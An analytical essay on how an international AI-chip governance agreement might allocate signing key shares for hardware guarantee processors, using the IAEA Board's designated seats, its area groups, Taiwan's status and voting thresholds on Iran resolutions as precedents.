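TSMC makes Nvidia processors in both Taiwan and Arizona. All of this production counts as Taiwan's if states are ranked by where chipmakers have their headquarters, but the Arizona output counts as the United States' if they are ranked by where the chips are made.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 1960. The IMO's founding convention required that at least eight members of its Maritime Safety Committee be "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. The court advised, by nine votes to five, that this was wrong. It held that the phrase referred to the tonnage registered in each country, which anyone could look up, and rejected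 a test that would require tracing who ultimately owned each ship.

Ownership is no easier to trace for chips. Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares, but most people would still consider it a Taiwanese company. The locations of its headquarters and factories are clearer.

Counting factories by location would change the rankings for fabrication and memory, but not for design and lithography. In fabrication, the American plants of Intel and TSMC would both count toward the United States' total. If the ranking measured the output of AI processors alone, the United States might overtake South Korea for second place. In memory, the United States would lose its second place, because Micron makes its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. The table below assumes that the United States does overtake South Korea in fabrication, and that Taiwan and Japan come second and third in memory.

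| State | Equal weights: headquarters | Equal weights: location | Other weights: headquarters | Other weights: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 5 | 28 | 29 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 5 | 21 | 27 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 23 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Japan | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| China | 4 | 3 | 20 | 17 |

Taiwan gains the most, because Micron's factories there add to its points from TSMC. South Korea falls from second place to last when fabrication and lithography count for more, even though it still leads in memory. If the United States did not overtake it in fabrication, South Korea would keep its 23 points and rank second behind Taiwan. Whether South Korea received one of four shares could therefore depend on a single comparison between its factories and those in Arizona.

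Lithography is hard to assign to one country. ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but it makes the light sources in San Diego and buys the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The Netherlands stays first if the measure is final assembly. Measuring the value of components would give some credit to the United States and Germany, but ASML would have to reveal what each part costs.

Whether to use factory location or company headquarters as the test depends on why a state gets a share. Location is more useful if the purpose is to make sure that every new chip contains a working guarantee processor, because a government can send inspectors into factories on its territory. Headquarters may matter more if the purpose is to bring in states that could withhold technology. For example, Taiwan could press TSMC to stop sending engineers and new processes to its Arizona plant. The United States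 could seize the plant but might struggle to keep it up to date.

A location test would also encourage governments to attract factories to gain a share. That might make the supply chain less fragile, but it would create more sites to inspect. A headquarters test would give states less reason to attract factories, although a company could move its headquarters much faster than a fabrication plant.

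An agreement could give one seat to the leading state in each production step, which would avoid weighting the steps and combining them into a single ranking. The United States would hold the seat for design, Taiwan for fabrication, the Netherlands for lithography and South Korea for memory. These four states lead whether companies are counted by where they are headquartered or where they produce. The method resembles the IAEA's rule of designating one state from each geographic area not represented in the top ten, but it uses production steps instead of areas.

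The negotiators would still have to choose the steps, which would be as political as choosing the weights. Adding photoresist would bring in Japan. Adding advanced packaging would probably give Taiwan a claim to a second share, so the agreement would need a rule on whether one state could hold two. China would get nothing unless the list included a step that it led, such as refining rare earths. Chipmaking equipment needs rare earths, but refining them has little to do with advanced chip technology.

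## Which governments could take a seat

Even if governments agreed on which states are most advanced, they would still have to decide which of those states get seats. In 1977 the IAEA's Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, although South Africa was plainly the most advanced nuclear state in Africa. Israel has no area group to put it forward for election. Taiwan, which fabricates most of the world's leading-edge chips, belongs to neither the IAEA nor the United Nations.

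### How South Africa lost its seat

*Into the Cold War*, a history of South Africa's early nuclear programme, quotes the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who explains that the country's diplomats helped to write the rule so that producing source materials counted as part of being "most advanced". South Africa had a great deal of uranium but was too isolated at the United Nations to hope for an elected seat. For two decades the Board designated it as the member for Africa.

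On 28 September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review this practice. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), gave two main grounds: that most members condemned apartheid, and that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent and so could not claim to represent the area.

South Africa replied the same day in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976), arguing that the Board could consider only technology, source materials and location, and that no conference resolution could change this. The wording of the Statute supports that reading. Article VI describes elected members as "representatives" of their areas, but requires only that the designated member be the most advanced one located in its area.

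South Africa was far ahead of Egypt in nuclear technology. It had run a research reactor since 1965 and a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1975, and it was one of the world's main uranium producers. Egypt had a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union and no enrichment plant.

The Board designated Egypt anyway, in June 1977. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977), a memorandum by the conference president that September, lists Egypt among the continuing and newly designated members and omits South Africa. Egypt had already won a two-year floating seat, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), so its designation left that seat vacant. Senegal won the seat with 75 of the 76 valid votes, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). At the same meeting, Zaire's delegate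 welcomed the change, saying that the balance that mattered was now between North and South rather than East and West.

Some Western governments disliked this kind of test. According to an IAEA committee report, Britain, Japan, the United States and West Germany argued in a 1977 dispute over South Africa's credentials that the committee should check whether the papers were in order and not judge a government's political character. Two years later the General Conference rejected the South African delegation's credentials.

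South Africa could not appeal the loss of its seat. It stayed in the Agency, kept enriching uranium and secretly built six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991. It regained the designated seat after apartheid ended, apparently in 1995. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the foreign ministry (DIRCO) attributes the seat to South Africa's "advanced nuclear infrastructure", which the country also had when it lost the seat in 1977. In 2016 South Africa became chair of the Board for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016).

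A chip producer whose share depended on a yearly decision by the other approvers could lose it in the same way. It would still make chips but would have less reason to install guarantee processors in them. Negotiators could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for removal in advance, such as selling unprotected chips. But a list that protected producers from political removal would also have protected South Africa, and the other African members would hardly have accepted South Africa as their area's permanent representative.

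### Israel and the states without an area

In an early Board election, probably that of 1957, Israel objected to being grouped with the countries of the Middle East and North Africa. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the Israeli delegate, Ernst Bergmann, protested that a governor from an Arab state would never represent Israel's interests. He abstained, and Egypt won 42 of a possible 48 votes.

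Relations got much worse after Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981. Fischer recounts that Arab states wanted the 1982 General Conference to suspend Israel's membership rights, but could not get the two-thirds majority this required. They proposed instead to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which took only a simple majority. The first count was a tie. Madagascar's delegate then said his vote had not been counted, and the proposal passed by one vote. The British and American delegations walked out. An agreement that made it hard to expel a member would therefore also need to make it hard to reject that member's delegates.

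By the 1990s Israel belonged to no area group. In 1996 the conference's president read out an agreed statement that every member should belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that the statement amounted to an Israeli proposal. Mayhew notes that Morocco's ambassador recommended South Africa as "a fine example" for Israel, because the African group had taken that country back once apartheid ended.

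In 1997 the Board's chair tried assigning member states to areas by proximity. A draft list in that year's IAEA papers did this "purely for electoral purposes" and put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area with Iran, Iraq and Syria. The next year Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could accept any solution that kept Israel out of that area until there was a comprehensive peace.

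The conference's 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board addressed this objection. It cannot take effect until the Board adopts and the conference confirms a list assigning every IAEA member state to an area. Each body must approve the list by 90% of those present and voting. On a full Board that means 32 of 35 votes, so four members could block it. If 180 states voted in the conference, 19 could block it there. Any later change to the list would need consensus within each area it affected.

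No such list exists officially. When Mayhew asked several governments whether anyone had drafted one, some said that even the existence of a list would be too sensitive to discuss, and others said there were several. The amendment is also far short of the ratifications it needs.

No area group has to admit a state, and the Agency's staff cannot assign a state to one. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 states without an area, and Mayhew counts 12 in September 2026. Article VI seems to give them one way onto the Board, because it does not require the ten most advanced members to come from any particular area. But the chair assumed in 1997 that a state without an area could not serve, and the Board does not appear to have designated one.

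### How Kazakhstan got into the Far East

Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium and hosts the Agency's reserve stock of reactor fuel, yet for three decades it could not stand for election. The areas also follow geography only loosely. The 1997 draft put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. A later paper by states sympathetic to the members without an area suggested Eastern Europe for Kazakhstan and Western Europe for Israel.

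In 2024 the same group suggested a penalty for any area group that left an application unanswered. The area group would give up one of its elected seats, one time only, to a state that belongs to no area. The proposal made no progress, although the conference had voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the area groups to be flexible.

Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan nominated itself for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill. Other members feared that the contest would disrupt the meeting. After negotiations on the conference floor, they agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. Mayhew reports that Kazakhstan asked for a separate decision on its own admission, possibly so that any opponent would have to reject it specifically and fairly openly. The group admitted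 Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan gained only the right to compete for a seat, which it got by making a refusal embarrassing. A chip agreement could avoid such contests by naming each participant's area in the text it signs. If it does not, the producers' shares should not depend on areas. China, Japan and South Korea all belong to the Far East, and Taiwan would have to be placed there too. Under the consensus condition of 1999, China alone could keep Taiwan off any list that did not already include it.

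### Taiwan and the IAEA since 1971

Taiwan's government was once an ordinary member of the IAEA. It joined as the Republic of China and, as "China", held the Far East's elected seat on the Board in 1963. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China, and the IAEA's Board did the same that December. The People's Republic did not join until 1984, so neither government was a member for twelve years.

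Inspections in Taiwan continued throughout. Taipei had concluded a safeguards agreement with the Agency in 1969, and a second, with the United States as a third party, took effect in December 1971. The Agency still applies both. It calls the island "Taiwan, China" and treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

A chip agreement could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. Under a contract with Taiwan's authorities and the United States, inspectors could check at TSMC's plants that each AI processor had a working guarantee processor. Beijing would only have to accept the kind of arrangement it has tolerated in the nuclear field for decades.

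But this arrangement gives Taiwan obligations without a vote. Taiwan had good reason to agree in 1971, when it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection. It still depends on American protection, but the rest of the world now depends on its chips, so it could reasonably ask to help write the rules its factories would have to implement.

### Taiwan under other names

Taiwan takes part in several international bodies under names that do not imply it is a state. Three of them deal directly with trade or technology.

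| Forum | Taiwan's name | Who takes part | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | States and territories that control their own trade policy | Binding rules, normally by consensus |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Chinese Taipei | 21 "economies" | Voluntary commitments, by consensus |
| Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) | Chinese Taipei | Six chip-producing governments and authorities | Recommendations on chip trade and regulation |

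The WTO is the strongest precedent for including Taiwan because Taiwan is a full member with binding rights. China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan three weeks later. A chip agreement could likewise admit Taiwan by opening its seats to any state or territory that licenses its own chip plants and exports, as Taiwan does.

Beijing would probably insist on joining before Taiwan, as it did with the WTO in 2001. It might also use the membership definition to seek seats for Hong Kong and Macau, which are separate WTO members too, but neither would qualify for a reserved seat that required a lead in some step of production. Giving Taiwan power inside China would be a harder concession, because Taiwan can hold up a new trade agreement in the WTO, but as an approver it could help decide what computers in Shanghai were allowed to do.

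APEC requires less of Beijing because China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all joined in 1991 as "economies", under an understanding that also limits which officials Taiwan may send. Taiwan's president, for example, sends an envoy to the leaders' summit instead of attending. A chip agreement could copy both the term and the limits. However, APEC's commitments are voluntary, so it is a better model for a technical committee than for a group that signs rulesets. Taiwanese engineers on such a committee could report that a draft rule would not work, but those who approve the rules could ignore them.

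The Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) already has nearly the right members: China, Chinese Taipei, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States. They include every leading producer, with the Netherlands represented through the EU. They discuss matters such as tariffs, subsidies and intellectual property, and an industry council advises them. A chip agreement could adopt the same members and names without asking Beijing to recognise anyone new. Beijing would still have to agree to give members of a discussion forum the power to block changes to each other's chips.

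Taiwan also belongs to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, where it has binding duties and takes part in decisions. It joined as a "fishing entity", through an instrument separate from the treaty that states signed, and China is a member as well. A "chip-producing entity" could accept a set of rules in the same way.

Whatever the name, Taiwan's place would have to be permanent. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but it needed a new invitation from the World Health Organization each year, and the invitations stopped after it elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. A place that needed renewal every year, like an IAEA designated seat, would give Beijing a regular occasion to object.

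Combining the WTO's membership rule with the GAMS list looks like the most workable route. Beijing has accepted each separately, although relations with Taipei were better and the stakes were lower both times. If Beijing refused, Taiwan could still be inspected, as it is under nuclear safeguards, but someone else would have to hold the share based on Taiwan's factories.

### Shares for the European Union or for companies

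A share for the European Union would avoid the dispute over how much of an ASML lithography machine is Dutch and how much is German. The IAEA admits only states, but there is a precedent in the WTO, where the EU is a member alongside its own member states.

The EU would have difficulty deciding when to sign. It normally makes foreign policy by unanimity, so any of 27 governments could hold up a new ruleset. Its usual voting rule for legislation requires 15 states with 65% of the population, which is faster but would let the others outvote the Netherlands, whose government licenses ASML's exports. One solution is to split the EU's key into two fragments and require both for a signature. The Dutch government would hold one, and the member states would decide by majority when to use the other. This would give the Netherlands a veto without letting it sign alone.

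Companies could also hold shares. There is precedent for giving private parties votes, since the ILO's Governing Body has 14 regular seats for employers and 14 for workers, alongside 28 for governments. If TSMC held the share for fabrication, Beijing would not have to deal with Taipei as an approver.

Giving a share to TSMC would probably not satisfy Beijing for long. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of the company and can pass laws that bind it, so Taipei might control the share in practice. A share for Nvidia could become a second American share if Washington dictated how the company signed. Companies also have commercial interests in the rules, so Nvidia could refuse a safe ruleset that made a competitor's chips more attractive.

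A narrower role would suit companies better. A chip could require signatures from both its manufacturer and the approvers before accepting an update. The manufacturer's signature, which Nvidia's H100 already requires, would certify that the update works on the hardware, and the approvers' signatures would show that they consent to what it permits. The manufacturer could still delay the update by withholding its signature, so the agreement would need a deadline and an independent laboratory that could certify the update instead.

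### One share for every area

The IAEA's rule also gives a designated seat to the most advanced member in each area that has none of the ten leading members. If a chip agreement reserved five seats for the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China, those seats would cover North America, Western Europe and the Far East. Under the same rule, the other five areas would each get a seat, doubling the number of reserved seats to ten.

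| Area | Likely candidates | Main connection to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Mexico, Brazil | Mexico assembles AI servers; Brazil packages memory chips |
| Eastern Europe | Russia, Czechia | Russia designs and makes older types of chip; Czechia makes power chips |
| Africa | Morocco | Assembly and testing, mostly of chips for cars |
| Middle East and South Asia | Israel, India | Israel has an Intel fabrication plant and Nvidia design centres; India has many chip designers and new packaging plants |
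| South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia, Singapore | Malaysia packages and tests chips; Singapore fabricates memory and older logic chips |

Only some of these countries could affect the supply of AI chips. Israel, Malaysia and Singapore have a fair claim to a seat, and India may have one later. A country that assembles car chips has no special knowledge of guarantee processors, and the other approvers would lose little if it left. If the agreement counted minerals, as the IAEA counts uranium, the African share might go to the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its tantalum, a metal used in electronic components.

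The clause would also give seats to some politically awkward governments. Russia would have a strong claim in Eastern Europe, although the United States and its allies forbid their companies to sell it advanced chips. Israel has the best claim in the Middle East and South Asia based on chip fabrication, but its neighbours have kept it out of that regional group.

The best argument for the regional clause is that it can bring in countries before they become important. In 1957 Japan held its seat only as the most advanced member in the Far East, but it now ranks among the ten most advanced members in the world. India has probably also moved from a regional seat into the top ten. Including India early in a chip agreement might make it easier to regulate Indian chip factories later. The argument is weaker for regions where no country is building an industry that could make AI chips.

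The clause would make more sense if it rewarded using chips instead of producing them. Each remaining area's share could go to the country with the most AI computing power in its data centres. That country would have a direct interest in the rules, and inspectors would need to count its chips anyway. In Africa the share would probably go to South Africa, and in the Middle East and South Asia to India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Countries might then buy chips partly to win a share, but the agreement could limit this by counting only chips that had been in use for several years.

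Letting each area elect the holder of its seat would be even simpler, and it would have spared the African members from being represented by South Africa for two decades. But it would work only if every state belonged to an area in which it could vote, and the IAEA has not managed to place Israel in one.

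## Whether a Board seat and a key share carry the same power

The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, whereas a chip would accept a new ruleset only if it carried a fixed number of valid signatures. Depending on that number, a reserved key share could give a government about as much power as a designated Board seat or far more.

### How the designated members' share of votes has changed

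The states in designated seats began with a majority on the Board and lost it in 1973. The first three columns of figures below come from Mayhew. The last two show how many votes make a two-thirds majority if every member votes, and how many can block one.

| Board | Seats | Designated | Designated share | Votes for two-thirds | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 57% | 16 | 8 |
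| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 52% | 17 | 9 |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 35% | 23 | 12 |
| Since China's seat | 35 | 13 | 37% | 24 | 12 |
| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 43 | 18 | 42% | 29 | 15 |

Before 1973, the designated members had enough votes to pass any ordinary decision by themselves, but they rarely all agreed because they included both the United States and the Soviet Union. That year's amendment ended their majority but left them with 12 of 34 votes, just enough to block a decision that needed two-thirds.

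Few Board decisions need a two-thirds majority. The IAEA Statute requires one for the budget and lets the Board add other questions, and the Board's own rules require one to appoint a Director General. Any group with more than a third of the votes can therefore block a candidate for that post.

These numbers help explain why Belgium said in 1985 that no reform could succeed without the "blocking third". Belgium may have meant the designated members or the Western ones, two groups that overlapped. In 1973 each group had 12 votes, counting as Western the members from North America and Western Europe, together with Australia and Japan.

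The 1977 proposal to add five elected seats would have created a Board of 39, where blocking a two-thirds majority takes 14 votes. Even the 1978 proposal to add only two would have raised the number to 13 and left both groups one vote short. China's seat enlarged the Board to 35, where 12 votes are still enough to block.

This may be why the members accepted a seat for China without discussion after failing to agree on two elected seats. Opponents of enlargement mostly talked about efficiency in public, but Belgium's remark suggests that at least some governments had calculated how it would affect votes. Spain's plan for 44 seats, which Belgium supported, fits this explanation, because blocking would have taken 15 votes and the Western group would have had exactly 15 if Australia and Japan had kept their designated seats.

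### Thirty-five keys instead of 35 votes

Suppose an AI agreement copied the present Board, with 35 equal key shares, 13 of them reserved for chip producers and 22 elected. If the signing threshold is *t*, blocking a change takes 35 − *t* + 1 holders.

| Signing threshold | Can the 22 elected holders act alone? | Reserved holders whose signatures are needed | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
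| 18 | Yes | None | 18 |
| 24 | No | At least 2 | 12 |
| 35 | No | All 13 | 1 |

With a threshold of 18, the closest to the Board's ordinary rule, the elected holders could change the ruleset even if all 13 producers objected. A reserved share would guarantee a producer a part in the decision but would not protect it from hostile rules, and that protection was the best reason for giving it a share.

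The balance shifts at a threshold of 23, where the elected holders start to need at least one producer's signature and the producers can block a change if all 13 refuse to sign. At 24 the producers can block a change even if one of them signs. But any 12 elected holders can block one too, so the higher threshold doesn't favour producers in particular. At 35 every holder has a veto, and the only advantage of a reserved share is that its holder never has to win an election.

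The agreement would also have to protect the threshold. A majority of the IAEA's Board cannot abolish the designated seats, because that requires an amendment approved by two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and accepted by two-thirds of the member states. But if a chip's firmware contained the threshold and the list of keys, any 18 holders who could sign an ordinary update could also sign one that deleted the other 17 keys. Building the list into the hardware would prevent this, but would make it harder to replace a holder.

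### When an abstention counts as a refusal

On the Board, an abstention reduces the number of votes a proposal needs. In July 2009 Yukiya Amano of Japan won the vote for Director General by 23 to 11. One member abstained, so only 34 votes counted and 23 were enough. If that member had voted against him, he would have needed 24.

On a chip, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, because the chip would receive no signature whether a government objected, was undecided or had lost its key. The Board's vote count leaves out members that have lost their vote by failing to pay their contributions, while a chip would treat their missing signatures as refusals.

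The Board's votes on Iran show how much this matters. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists how each member voted, and the IAEA memorandum on that year's designations shows which members held designated seats.

| Members | For | Against | Abstained | No voting rights |
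|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Elected | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The resolution passed easily, with 19 of the 22 votes cast. If those 19 votes had been signatures, they would have met a threshold of 18 but fallen five short of a threshold of 24. Of the 16 states whose signatures would have been missing, only three voted against the resolution.

The designated members split on the resolution. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. With a threshold of 24 votes, the five that withheld support would have needed seven elected members to join them to block it. A council made up only of the 13 designated members would have had trouble passing it, since eight votes is short of two-thirds.

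The Board passed another resolution on Iran that November, again with 19 votes. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that China, Niger and Russia voted against it but does not name the 12 members that abstained, so we know only partly how designated and elected members voted. The four sponsors (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) all held designated seats, as did China and Russia.

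Support then grew to 21 votes for a resolution in June 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council with 23 votes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). For comparison, the table also includes a November 2022 resolution, with the vote count from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*.

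| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Support among votes cast | 18 signatures | 24 signatures | 35 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 93% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 86% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 86% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 88% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
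| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 88% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

All five resolutions would have passed if the Board had required two-thirds of the votes cast. Four would have failed if 24 signatures were required, but only because abstentions and absences would have counted as refusals. The September 2026 resolution would have fallen one signature short.

Governments might behave differently if they were signing rulesets. Abstaining on the Board matters little when a resolution is going to pass anyway. If an abstention could defeat a proposal, its sponsors would press undecided governments harder, and in September 2026 they needed to persuade only one. But a resolution on Iran requires little of most members, while a ruleset would bind their own data centres, so some might be slower to agree.

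A chip could allow for abstentions if each holder had a separate key. An undecided government would sign a statement that it was abstaining, and the chip would subtract it from the total before calculating two-thirds. With the 11 abstentions of June 2025, the total would fall from 35 to 24 and the threshold to 16, so 19 signatures would be enough. Governments that sent nothing would still count as refusing. A joint key would make abstentions difficult to count, because the chip would receive only one finished signature.

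States can still resist or block the effects of a Board resolution after it passes. Davenport reports that after the November 2025 resolution, Iran formally ended an agreement on resuming inspections at bombed sites. The September 2026 resolution opened the way to sanctions, but China and Russia can veto those in the Security Council, so losing the Board vote still left them a way to protect Iran. A signed ruleset would take effect on the chips without any further vote, so a state that tolerates being outvoted in Vienna might insist on a veto over the ruleset.

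### How Aarne and Petrie's signing scheme works

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, the approvers must agree unanimously to change the ruleset, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend it. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Each update specifies how long it lasts, and a clock on the device tracks the time. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct faults quickly. Later ones could last longer, although the approvers might shorten the period again if AI began to change faster.

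An IAEA resolution remains valid if the Board does nothing, but the approvers must replace or extend a three-month ruleset four times a year to keep the chips running.

Aarne and Petrie point out that cheating would be easier if any one approver could extend the rules. Suppose five approvers learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter ruleset. One of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

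If extensions require a majority, a cheat needs accomplices. Another remedy is to design chips so that outsiders can verify which version they are running and so that they cannot return to an earlier one. But a government could claim that some chips were lost in transit after moving them to a secret data centre. A third possibility is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or date every signature and be unable to approve two rulesets for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

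### Arguments for and against vetoes

The main argument for requiring every approver's signature is that it prevents a majority from using the rules for its own political purposes. A new restriction would pass only if all the approvers thought the danger justified it. Aarne and Petrie also consider a broader argument based on consent, which is that because advanced AI could threaten everyone, its development should perhaps continue only while all the major stakeholders agree.

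That argument could justify letting each approver veto extensions too, so that any of them could halt development. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto applied only to chips used for research and development. The chips that run hospitals or power grids could follow a permanent baseline ruleset that did not allow such research.

When every approver has a veto, the one most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a danger that worries all the others. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of supporting a new rule, five would all support it 59% of the time, nine 39% of the time, 13 25% of the time and 35 less than 3% of the time. Allies tend to agree, so the real decline would probably be slower.

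This assumes the approvers start with permissive rules and want to tighten them. Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite case, in which a serious accident leads states to ban all large computations and then allow specific kinds one by one. Each exception would need every approver's signature, so the most cautious approver would in effect decide which ones passed. Chip producers that sell AI hardware might then lose more from another state's veto than they gained from their own.

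The alternative is to accept a change when any *k* of *n* votes approve it. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. To block a change alone, a state would need at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. With 35 votes and a threshold of 24, that is 12 votes, so at most two states could each have a veto. If the United States and China each had 12, the others would share the remaining 11.

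Aarne and Petrie see one reason a major state might agree to go without a veto. A supermajority could restrain any country that was becoming too powerful, and governments might welcome this if they did not know which country it would be. There is little such uncertainty with chips, because the United States leads in both chip design and computing power. It would therefore expect other states to use such a rule mainly against it.

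### What reserved shares would add

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a reserved share would be much more powerful than a designated seat. China and Russia hold designated seats and still lost all five votes on Iran. As approvers in the scheme, either could block a new ruleset alone, and so could a much smaller state such as the Netherlands.

Reserved shares would also affect extensions. Suppose the approvers are at first the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states. All three must sign a new ruleset, but any two can extend the old one. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each got a reserved share because of their place in the chip supply chain, a new ruleset would need six signatures and an extension would need four.

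The United States and the three suppliers could then extend the rules without China or the bloc. They could also stop every chip, because three refusals are enough to prevent an extension. China and the bloc together could do neither. China would keep its veto over new rules, but it would lose much of its influence over how long the existing ones lasted.

The suppliers would not always side with the United States, especially on rules that hurt their own companies. But the Netherlands and South Korea both voted with it on Iran in June 2025, while China voted the other way. China would probably assume the suppliers might do the same on chips, and could reasonably see three reserved shares as three more votes for the United States.

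One solution is to let the suppliers sign new rulesets but not extensions. They could still block hostile rules but could not help shut down other countries' chips. However, each supplier would add another veto, making the rules harder to update.

Another solution is to give the three suppliers one shared signature, which any two of them could produce. An extension would then need three of four approvers. The United States and the suppliers could not extend the rules without China or the bloc. They could still block an extension together, as could China and the bloc. Each supplier would lose its individual veto and could protect itself only with the support of another supplier.

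If producers accepted a key share that resembled a designated seat, they would have a regular place among 35 holders and could be outvoted. If a rule needed 23 signatures, the 13 producers could block a hostile one without help from elected holders, but only if the United States and China both refused to sign.

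## How a reserved list ages

A producer's protection would also depend on how long it kept its share. The IAEA's Board can replace its designated members every year. In practice, the same states have kept these seats for almost seventy years, while nuclear technology has spread to many others.

### The states that stayed

All ten states that held seats as "most advanced" members in 1957 held them again in 1973, when West Germany and Italy joined the list. China joined in 1984. Counting Russia in place of the Soviet Union, every state on the 1973 list except Italy also had a designated seat in 2025–26.

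Some states have not held their reserved seats continuously. South Africa lost its seat for political reasons from 1977 until the 1990s. Brazil and Argentina regularly swap seats, with one holding Latin America's designated seat while the other holds an elected one. The early Board lists in Mayhew and recent election announcements, such as IAEA (2023), show the pattern.

| Board | Brazil | Argentina |
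|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Designated | Elected |
| 1963 | Elected | Designated |
| 1973 | Designated | Elected |
| 2020–22 | Designated | Elected |
| 2022–24 | Elected | Designated |
| 2024–26 | Designated | Elected |
| 2026–27 | Elected | Designated (inferred) |

The last row is partly an inference. Brazil won an elected seat in September 2026, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), so it could not also hold the designated seat, which almost certainly went to Argentina.

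The swap gets around the ban on immediate re-election and keeps both countries on the Board, but it doesn't fit the Statute very well, because the most advanced nuclear state in Latin America is unlikely to change every two years.

Western European states share one of their four designated seats more widely. Sweden held it in 2020–21, Finland in 2023–24, Belgium in 2024–25 and the Netherlands in 2025–26. Finland and the Netherlands held it immediately after an elected term, and Belgium immediately before one, so each secured three consecutive years on the Board. Italy's elected term ended in September 2026, which would make it a natural candidate for 2026–27.

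The other eleven designated seats do not rotate. Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States held them in each of those years. Luxembourg Forum's *Board of Governors Elects New Chair and Other Officers* (2009) lists the same eleven on the 2009–10 Board, along with both Argentina and Brazil. That Board also had five Western European members besides France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Western Europe has only four elected seats, so one of the five must have held the shared designated seat.

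Mayhew quotes the United States as saying in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members", but does not say which they were. Only ten seats then belonged to the "most advanced" states, and the swap between Argentina and Brazil may explain the difference. Nine holders never changed: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina and Brazil shared the tenth seat, but both were on the Board, which makes eleven. By the same count, there are now thirteen permanent members.

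### The review of 1969–73

The first thorough review of the list began because the Agency's job had changed. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. At a United Nations conference that year, these states asked for a Board that would reflect the Agency's new responsibilities and include a wider range of developing countries.

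The General Conference then asked the Board how its membership could reflect progress in peaceful nuclear technology and a fair geographical spread without making the Board less effective. A committee of the whole Board started work in 1969 and had eight competing proposals by February 1970. Singapore's delegate compared Article VI to a hornets' nest that should be disturbed as rarely as possible, and asked the sponsors to abandon "their preoccupation with the present" and make the rule more flexible.

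Italy's successful proposal, which had 27 co-sponsors, replaced the fixed number of "most advanced" members with a new fixed number, nine. Of the 23 Board members that commented on the rival amendments, 20 supported it. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to reduce the number to seven because they expected Western Europe to gain two more permanent seats. The conference kept nine, and West Germany and Italy took the two seats.

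Raising the number from five to nine added only those two states to the Board. The other two new places among the "most advanced" went to countries that already held designated seats as the leading members of their areas, probably Japan and India.

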